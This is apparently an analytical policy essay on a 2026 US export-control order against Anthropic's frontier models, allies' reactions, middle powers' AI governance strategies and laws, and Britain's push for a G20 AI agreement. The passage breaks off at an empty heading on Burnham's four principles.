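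Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. It later found in its own tests that several weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and Rasser wrote in July that it was unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. But if Anthropic was right, the order cut off access to an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

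American organizations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, which restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

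### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on the department's powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners. The department often sends private letters of this type about chips, but they normally concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

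Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. Congress was considering a bill to regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown took this as a sign that the department needed new authority to regulate it.

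The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to sharing software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not count it as an export when a company gives that version to a foreigner inside the United States.

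An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the suit may never settle the question. The department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### How allies reacted

Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week. Andrea Renda, a researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset".

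In Evian, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both Europe and the United States gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because they use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (The National (2026)). The G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In a joint statement, they promised closer coordination on AI and assigned finance officials and regulators to study its effects on financial stability (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)).

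The Europeans were mainly asking for access, not a share in the decision. An official from the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, came closer to asking for a share when he told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process and apply "similar standards in controlling such technologies".

Banks, law firms and government offices had been rushing to adopt the software. Mathilde Velliet, an analyst at the French institute Ifri, expected the French developer Mistral to benefit in the long run, according to Ifri's *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*. Most European users probably lost little in the short run. Shamir (2026) pointed out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and nearly as capable, and that free open models were only months behind.

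Cyber defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding weaknesses. Before June, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier preview, according to Al Jazeera (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the preview after the order, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

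ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it access, and could not yet use the newer version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The export controls account for only 18 days of this delay. For the rest of the summer, Anthropic was coordinating foreign access with Washington, and negotiations continued over how far ENISA could use the model, so it is hard to say who was responsible. At the recent pace of progress, the longest cyber tasks a three-month-old model can complete are only about two-thirds as long as those the newest model can.

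### What the shutdown proves

Lutnick's order was a binding safety restriction that one state imposed on all the others. Allies had no vote on it and could not appeal it. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted. The administration is evidently willing to restrict AI when it thinks the danger is serious and it controls the restriction.

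The case is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off an ally for supporting a treaty. Lutnick demanded nothing from foreign governments, and Americans lost the models too. Shamir thought it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export law because it was the most readily available tool. Others suspected a link to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Allies were not the target in either account, but a hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it.

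The shutdown also hurt the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compared the shutdown with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. Those leaks led foreign customers to look for European data centres and suppliers, and the distrust lasted for years. Kerry counted about 46 governments funding about 135 national AI projects in 2026. Many of these projects must have started before June, and few may match an American model. But each further cut-off would give governments another reason to pay for them.

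Rasser wants Congress to replace emergency letters with a permanent agency that reviews the security of frontier models. It would have new legal powers to act in emergencies, remedies proportionate to the danger, and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. Rasser also proposes a path towards mutual recognition with allies. Under such an arrangement, the American agency and Britain's AI Security Institute might accept each other's tests.

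Recognition as testers would give allies more than the trusted-partner scheme discussed in Evian, because a recognised tester helps to decide whether a model is dangerous, whereas a trusted partner receives it on American terms. But Washington would presumably still make the final decision about an American model, and few allies have a testing institute as capable as Britain's.

### Chips and cloud computing

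Withholding chips works more slowly than withholding a model. An ally that can no longer buy American chips can keep using those already in its data centres, but it falls behind as others expand.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe for access to advanced chips, although both tiers included many NATO members. Trump dropped the plan, and Washington has since focused on allies' Chinese customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, American rules have required a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operates, and the Commerce Department restated this in May 2026.

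Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. Washington tightened its rules on this remote access in November 2026, Business Standard reported. A Japanese company that rents a large share of its computing power to a Chinese developer might now have to seek a licence or give up the customer, even if Japanese law allows the contract. Although the rules are aimed at China, Washington can use chips in this way to set part of an ally's trade policy.

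Cloud services can stop quickly. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, cited this as a precedent but thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office and hosting services was unlikely. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

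### Defence and intelligence

Allies would find military support hardest to replace. European air forces plan to fly American F-35 fighters for decades and depend on American parts and software updates. They also rely on American satellites to detect missiles and find targets.

Washington has withheld such support before. It removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences. In March 2025 it stopped sharing some intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. New Zealand's case is the closest parallel to a dispute over weapons rules. It kept refusing nuclear-armed ships after it lost the American defence guarantee, and later made the policy law. But New Zealand has no hostile neighbour, and Estonia, which borders Russia, could hardly take the same risk.

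The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions is a more encouraging precedent for allies. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined it without the United States and kept their alliances. One clause allows members to conduct military operations with states that still use the weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause, which would remove one practical reason for Washington to punish members. There is no public evidence that Washington has threatened to withdraw protection over such a treaty.

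### Trade pressure on digital rules

Washington has tried most openly to change allies' digital rules through trade. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, many of them American. Canada agreed two days later to drop the tax, and the talks resumed. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so it could not have found other buyers quickly.

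Two months later, Trump threatened on social media to impose tariffs on countries, including allies, with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In November 2025 Lutnick told the EU that lower steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to its digital rules. The next month Washington suspended a technology agreement with Britain that included cooperation on AI. The New York Times reported that the two governments disagreed over digital regulation and food standards.

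The EU is less exposed than Canada because it sends only about a fifth of its goods exports to the United States. In July 2026, while the EU was still asking for access to Mythos 5, a Commission spokesman told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". In November 2025, the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so the proposal does not show that American pressure worked.

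Washington could also attach conditions to the AI packages it helps American companies sell. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, suggests that the US government might offer restricted technology only to countries that buy American products at every level, from chips to applications. A European developer such as Mistral could supply the model in a package only by special exemption, and only in its home country. Such conditions are still only a possibility. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July and had not yet announced which it would accept.

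None of these trade disputes concerned autonomous weapons, and a ban on those weapons would cost American technology companies little foreign revenue. An ally would run a greater risk of a dispute if it required safety tests before an American company could sell a frontier model there, because Trump could easily call the requirement discriminatory.

### What allies could withhold

The United States also depends on its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking. In principle, any of these countries could disrupt the production of American AI chips.

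American developers need foreign workers and customers too. Lutnick's June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the new models, and he had to exempt them two weeks later. Shamir argued that keeping them out would have been like telling Anthropic to stop developing models. Developers also need more computing power, and Anthropic agreed in May to rent capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. Shamir therefore suggests that Europe build data centres for American companies and gain influence as their host. Washington might then have more to lose from a restriction, but American companies have to obey American orders wherever their servers are.

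China has shown that a country can win concessions by using its control over supplies that others need. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them, and in exchange the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its own export restrictions to more companies, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

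Allies have rarely tried anything similar, partly because their threats would take effect slowly. Suppose chipmakers use 100 advanced lithography machines and plan to add 20 in the next year. If the Netherlands stopped all sales, chipmakers would end the year with 17% fewer machines than planned but would lose none of their existing production. A ban on spare parts would work faster, but it would hurt factories in Taiwan and South Korea first, because they make most of the world's advanced chips.

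Washington can also retaliate against the suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources developed and built in California. Samsung and SK Hynix need annual American licences to send chipmaking tools to their factories in China, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology company Introl. China can bear American retaliation more easily, since it does not rely on American forces for its defence.

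Using leverage can also weaken it. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korea then paid for domestic production and found other suppliers for some of the chemicals. A Dutch or Japanese embargo would give Washington the same incentive to find alternatives. Also, no ally wants to lose customers for the benefit of the others.

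The allies could still ask for something in return for cooperation. In late June 2026, while the controls on Anthropic's models were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. They could have delayed signing until Washington guaranteed access to the models, or at least notice before another cut-off. The controls ended within days, so they may have asked privately, but no such guarantee has become public.

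## How middle powers position themselves

The EU, Japan and South Korea could bargain harder over access to American AI if they acted together. Many writers urge "middle powers" to do so, but disagree about which countries the term covers and what those countries should try to achieve.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations define middle powers in different ways. Some use the term for states that rank just below the great powers in capability, such as the size of their economies and armed forces. Others judge diplomatic conduct, above all whether a government works through international bodies, builds coalitions and mediates in conflicts. Norway, with fewer than six million people, qualifies more easily on conduct than on capability. Governments also call themselves middle powers, as Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia did when they formed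 a diplomatic group in 2013.

Whether India is a middle power depends on the definition. It has the world's largest population, nuclear weapons and one of the largest economies, so a ranking by capability might put it among the great powers. Its long record of organising non-aligned countries looks more like middle-power conduct. But Indian officials have said they want their country to be a "leading power", so it would not count as a middle power by self-description.

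The term "middle power" has a narrower meaning in AI policy. Chatham House applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but aim to influence how others develop, use and govern it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has used it for the "most advanced economies" outside those two countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the condition about wealth. That condition would have excluded Kenya, where legislators are considering some of the strictest duties for AI developers anywhere.

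Schwab and colleagues count a country as an AI middle power only if no company based there has trained a frontier model, which they define as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models, though both companies' estimated training compute is below the threshold. If Mistral trained one model above it, France would no longer count as a middle power, even though it would still depend on American chips as much as before.

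The choice of countries in a group can also change the conclusions about it. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, groups Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others, and finds that they favour international harmonisation and soft law, meaning guidance and codes without legal penalties. CERRE admits that these countries are not entirely alike. The generalisation would be weaker if the group included South Korea and Brazil, which both have binding rules.

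### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and territories and of the EU itself. They chose these twenty for regional spread and for the languages they could read. They scored each one on economic weight, defence, computing resources and similar measures to check that the sample covered a wide range. Kenya scored lowest and France highest.

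In June and July 2026, five researchers looked for provisions of four kinds:

- duties to assess large-scale risks from general-purpose AI;
- tests of AI systems, or checks on what developers claim about them;
- prohibitions, and any means of detecting breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

If a complete search found nothing, the study recorded the absence as a result. This makes it more useful than a list of AI laws, because readers can see what a government has left out.

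The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force. France and Germany are among the ten because their binding rules come from the EU. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is apparently another, because its only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

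Governments mostly agree on which subjects need rules, and 16 of the 20 have provisions on at least three of the four. But they have imposed very little on the companies that build the models. Six of the 136 provisions on testing are in binding law. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

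The paper's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but a later section lists a South Korean law that does. Either way, very few governments have imposed such a requirement.

The study also helps with the question of what human control of a general-purpose model would require, because four of the texts give different answers:

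| Where | How the text deals with loss of control |
|---|---|
| UAE | Ethical principles against AI systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people |
| New South Wales, Australia | Government agencies check for limits on self-replication and a real-time off switch |
| India | Guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions |
| EU | A voluntary code commits developers not to proceed in certain conditions |

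The four share no threshold or trigger, so negotiators would have no common starting point for an international rule. Of the 127 existing prohibitions that the researchers found, 90 ban a use of AI and 24 ban a capability, and none sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. Officials can punish a forbidden use only after it happens, whereas they can test for a capability before release.

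These figures describe law on paper. Companies in the ten jurisdictions without binding rules may still face pressure to follow official guidance. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the UAE that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. The sample is not representative, and the researchers built their categories partly from EU law, which favours the EU. They used an AI model to help extract about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one. Most importantly for the dispute over weapons, they left out defence and national security.

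### Four strategies and what they cost

A government that aligns with Washington buys American technology, adopts American export controls and joins American-led initiatives, hoping for secure access in return. The main drawback is less freedom to work with others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Under the draft, governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

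Hedging means keeping ties with more than one power or supplier so that none can dictate policy. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, recommends it for Southeast Asia, arguing that exclusive alignment with either power would be dangerous and leave the region with fewer options. Hedging means paying for some duplication. Suppose a health service spends €20 million a year to keep a second AI supplier ready, and losing its main supplier would cost it €10 million a day. An 18-day shutdown, the same length as the one in June, would cost €180 million. A second supplier that could prevent the whole loss would pay for itself if such a shutdown happened at least once every nine years.

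Middle powers that hedge assume that the great powers will tolerate it. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described Washington and large American companies as trying to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) warned that the two powers might leave others little room once they had settled their own strategies.

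Building national or shared capability reduces dependence directly, but it is slow and very expensive. In July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, and it does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. By comparison, five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Most new centres outside the United States will also run on American chips, so a country can own its models and still depend on Washington for the hardware.

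Joining a coalition for common rules costs the least money, but it takes diplomatic effort and risks American retaliation, and the rules may achieve little if they don't cover the main developers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that a coalition could gain influence by offering a service. If the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI systems or promises, technically capable third countries could run the audits and certification. The theory is plausible, but a broker needs both sides to give it access, and an American ally might struggle to persuade China that it is neutral.

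*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths over an unattainable independence. These groups could build technology together, agree on rules, or both. Governments routinely combine strategies. Germany, for example, relies on American forces for its defence, applies EU rules to American AI companies, and has started a shared technology project with Canada.

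The best combination depends on how AI develops. According to Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), what matters most is how fast the best models improve and how far they are ahead of cheap alternatives. If a free model is nearly as good as the best American one, hedging is easy and building a rival is wasteful. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has the means and a reason to restrict access, and a second supplier offers only a much weaker product. In that case, the paper advises middle powers to hold something the United States needs, such as a position in the chip supply chain.

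### How seven countries combine them

| Country | Main AI law or policy | Dependence on American technology | Recent position on international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | National strategy of June 2026, no general AI law | Cloud services and computing | Promised to help shape global norms (June 2026) |
| Japan | Promotion law of 2025 without penalties, and guidance | Nvidia chips for its main national project | Reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement on weapons (November 2026) |
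| South Korea | Binding AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026 | Advanced processors | Reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement on weapons (November 2026) |
| France, Germany | The EU's AI Act | Chips, cloud services and frontier models | Called for a mandate to negotiate on weapons (October 2026) |
| India | Voluntary guidelines of 2025, binding rules for online platforms | Chips, models and American-owned data centres | Favoured guidelines on weapons over a treaty (September 2026) |
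| UAE | Ethical principles and central bank guidance | American chips and partners for its largest data centres | Signed a declaration with Washington on protecting AI technology (November 2026) |

Canada has tried to reduce its dependence on the United States without regulating AI more strictly. Justin Trudeau's ministers hoped to be among the first to pass a general AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. paNOW (2025), a Canadian news site, reported that Mark Carney signalled a different approach when he became prime minister two months later. The site linked this change to a wider shift among governments after Vance's Paris speech against AI regulation.

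Carney launched Canada's new national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, eight days before Washington's order against Anthropic's models. He called Canada "highly dependent on foreign suppliers" for computing, cloud services and data storage, and warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*). *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) described the plan as a bid to lead the other middle powers.

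The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) sets out plans to spend C$700 million on affordable computing for smaller companies and C$50 million on the country's AI Safety Institute, and to introduce privacy and online safety laws. It also describes an alliance with Germany, launched in February, to share models, infrastructure and standards for testing. The government is vaguer about international rules. It wants to shape norms that "balance technological progress with public trust", but the strategy's chapter on alliances does not propose a treaty. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's priority was commercialisation, and that its voluntary code carried little weight because the main frontier developers had not signed it.

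Tapscott (2026) reports in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* that a group of foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their autumn summit in Montreal. Tapscott wants the charter to centre on technological sovereignty and global AI governance.

South Korea has done nearly the reverse. It joined Pax Silica before the EU did and relies on American forces, but it has written its own binding AI law. Developers must manage risk if their model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, is among the most advanced, and could have a severe impact. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10^25 operations, so a model trained with five times that amount would fall under the strictest EU rules but not Korea's risk-management duties. Korea's fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to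 impose them for at least the first year. The law therefore sets a useful precedent but places little burden on a rich American company.

Seoul is also funding competing groups of companies to build national models. Its science ministry, citing Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings considers the Korean total striking for a country with far fewer resources, though the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

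Japan's main project is Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Washington could still restrict its access to them. Japan regulates AI partly through government purchasing. Companies that want to sell generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements, and officials check the system again after a major update.

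France and Germany are the clearest case of governments that align with the United States on defence while regulating AI at home. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them against attack and report serious incidents, or face fines. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither government has to accept the same limits on its own armed forces. Both also want European suppliers, but Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia hardware and on financing and customers from Microsoft. France initially opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, then gave way.

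India hedges more openly and regulates lightly. Schwab and colleagues found twenty provisions in nine Indian documents, but only one document is binding. It covers online platforms, which can lose their legal protection over users' posts if they fail to act on certain AI-generated content. Indian officials have separated incident reporting from punishment, hoping that companies will report more. American companies are investing heavily in the country. Google and Microsoft together promised more than $30 billion in late 2025, mostly for data centres and cloud services.

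The UAE has aligned with Washington, but it has money and energy to offer. Chatham House calls this alignment "from a position of strength" and notes that the UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. In return, the UAE had to distance itself from China. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirati reaction to the June shutdown suggests that even a well-placed partner did not feel secure. Emirati documents contain nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control that Schwab and colleagues found, but these are mostly ethical principles that no regulator enforces.

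Across the seven countries, dependence on the United States does not determine how strictly a government regulates AI. South Korea is closely aligned with Washington and has a binding AI law, while Canada wants more distance from Washington and has no such law. Governments also seem more willing to regulate civilian AI than to accept limits on their armed forces, with France and Germany as partial exceptions.

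### Whether regulation can steer American developers

Many AI safety campaigners hope that middle powers can influence American companies through market rules or treaties. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this hope was always doubtful and is now untenable.

Leicht argues that the EU's data protection law changed company practices worldwide partly because officials negotiated it before most politicians paid attention. By the time opposition grew, companies had already built their systems around it. AI is already a major political issue everywhere, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on American companies. If an EU requirement became burdensome, developers could ask the US administration for help, and European governments would have to fear retaliation. Leicht doubts that the EU would enforce the requirement then. He also doubts that the transparency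 the EU has gained is worth much more than what California's SB 53 already requires.

Leicht is even more sceptical of treaties, because he sees no way Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He credits two campaign groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what success would take. He says they considered having middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks such a coalition would collapse, since each member would gain by defecting.

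Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and campaigners lose influence at home when they ask a government to use its scarce leverage on a global cause. He would rather campaigners helped middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and cyberattacks, and avoid mass poverty if income moves from their workers to American companies.

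Most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues identified apply to the deployment and purchase of AI, so middle powers have already moved in the direction Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues do not treat this as a failed attempt to control developers, because these governments may have different aims.

How easily a developer can comply with EU rules in Europe alone depends on what the rules require. If the EU requires documents, a developer can write them for Europe and sell the same model elsewhere without them. If it requires a safer model, the developer has to train or adapt a separate European version, withdraw from Europe, or sell the safer model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite one researcher who thinks AI rules mostly concern documents, and another who finds that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself. If the second researcher is right, Europe would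 have real influence over models sold elsewhere.

Each side has some evidence. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code, while Meta refused. The signatures show that American developers will accept some foreign rules, but these companies had already made many of the code's commitments. A stronger test would be an order from the AI Office to change or withdraw an important American model. If the EU kept the order in place after an American tariff threat, Leicht's central prediction would be wrong.

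Leicht's claim about harm is harder to assess, because he offers no measurements of how foreign regulation has affected American opinion. It has also looked weaker since September, when the heads of leading American developers called for slower development. He has not always thought that middle powers lack leverage. In *The Awareness Gap*, he suggested that they could slow AI by restricting chipmaking equipment or by regulating the use of AI in enough countries to reduce developers' revenue, though he called an equipment embargo a "desperation move".

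Leicht's criticism is about control over frontier development. It is much weaker against a weapons treaty, which would mainly require an ally to limit its own forces.

### The case for collective capability

Brookings agrees that rules are not enough, and calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". But it says access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. It wants Europe, Japan, South Korea and others to have enough capacity and choice that no supplier can dictate their policies, rather than to match the United States.

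The proposal concentrates on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less entrenched. China is already strong there. It accounted for more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and middle powers could not beat it on price. They could compete in hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a government may care more about who controls a system than about its cost. Members would share expensive resources, such as computing centres and large training runs, and build their own applications on them.

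Public purchasing would create the market. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the new computing centres. Japanese and South Korean companies could compete for European contracts, and European companies could compete for contracts in Japan and South Korea. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of standards work but no rival to the American providers.

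The obstacles are large. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Large new EU borrowing would need unanimous consent, and Japan and South Korea do not fully trust each other with technology. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or use security ties to discourage members. Brookings recommends stockpiles, several suppliers and software that can move between clouds, but these also cost money.

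Leicht wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's write-up of an interview with him. He thinks a country without such models would have little defence if a dominant power wanted its land or resources. His disagreement with Brookings is therefore partly about what to build. If general-purpose models become the main source of economic power, a coalition that specialised in hospital systems and robots would still depend on Washington for the most valuable technology.

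Brookings would reply that a coalition cannot win a spending race. Leicht's plan would cost $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies were expected to invest in 2026. Free Chinese models close to the frontier also make it harder to justify paying for another model. The blogger guywj adds in *The Future's Not Set* that AI may split into specialised models and hardware, which would make a single huge bet on the frontier a costly mistake. guywj suggests that allies take a smaller joint step first.

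The two sides also differ on purchasing. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht considers it neutral to ask every supplier for evidence about its system, but sees favouring domestic suppliers as a first step towards harmful protectionism. Brookings wants contracts to depend on security, performance and reciprocity rather than nationality alone, and would still use American or Chinese open models where they are safe and cheap. In practice, the difference may be small if members write fair criteria, but large if each government protects its own national champion.

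Governments can also introduce guardrails through their purchasing rules, without a treaty. Japan already requires tests from companies that sell generative AI to its government. If the EU and South Korea required the same tests, an American developer could prepare the evidence once for all three. Washington would find it harder to call the requirement discriminatory if European, Japanese and Korean suppliers had to meet it too. But the requirement would cover only the systems that governments buy, and a developer could refuse to sell to them if the tests cost more than the contracts were worth.

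## Britain's attempt to broker an agreement

Besides shared purchasing rules, Britain hopes that the G20, which includes the United States and China, will agree in 2027 on safeguards for frontier AI. At the same time, it is buying more AI for its armed forces and resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In 2022 British ministers told existing regulators to regulate the uses of AI lightly, and imposed no new rules on the companies that built the models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, explains that the release of ChatGPT late that year raised concerns that this was not enough. Rishi Sunak's government responded in 2023 by hosting the Bletchley Park summit and setting up the AI Safety Institute but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models.

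The Bletchley summit gave Britain some standing with both great powers, which signed its declaration. Britain then supported an international scientific report on AI safety by 100 experts. The report's advisory panel included representatives of the United States and China, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that China's leaders repeatedly praised the summit's role.

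The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Labour has not yet passed such a law. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the meeting as an adjustment to "post-election political realities", with less appetite for regulation.

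Three days after the summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so its work changed less than the new name suggested. Washington removed the word "safety" from its own centre's name only in June, so Britain was not simply copying it. But British ministers could have guessed what the new American administration would like.

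### Burnham's change of course

In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that nobody should see this as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

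Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. He has admitted that he at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico analysis. In September, more than 70 members of Parliament asked him to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory requirements before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

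Later that month, about ten days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Burnham promised to use the G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*) and said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). But in October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

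On 30 November, a day after the AI Security Institute sent him its warning, Burnham set out four principles to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. One of its members published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham told the committee that people in the AI companies, including Anthropic, had themselves said "intervention is needed".

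### What the four principles would require

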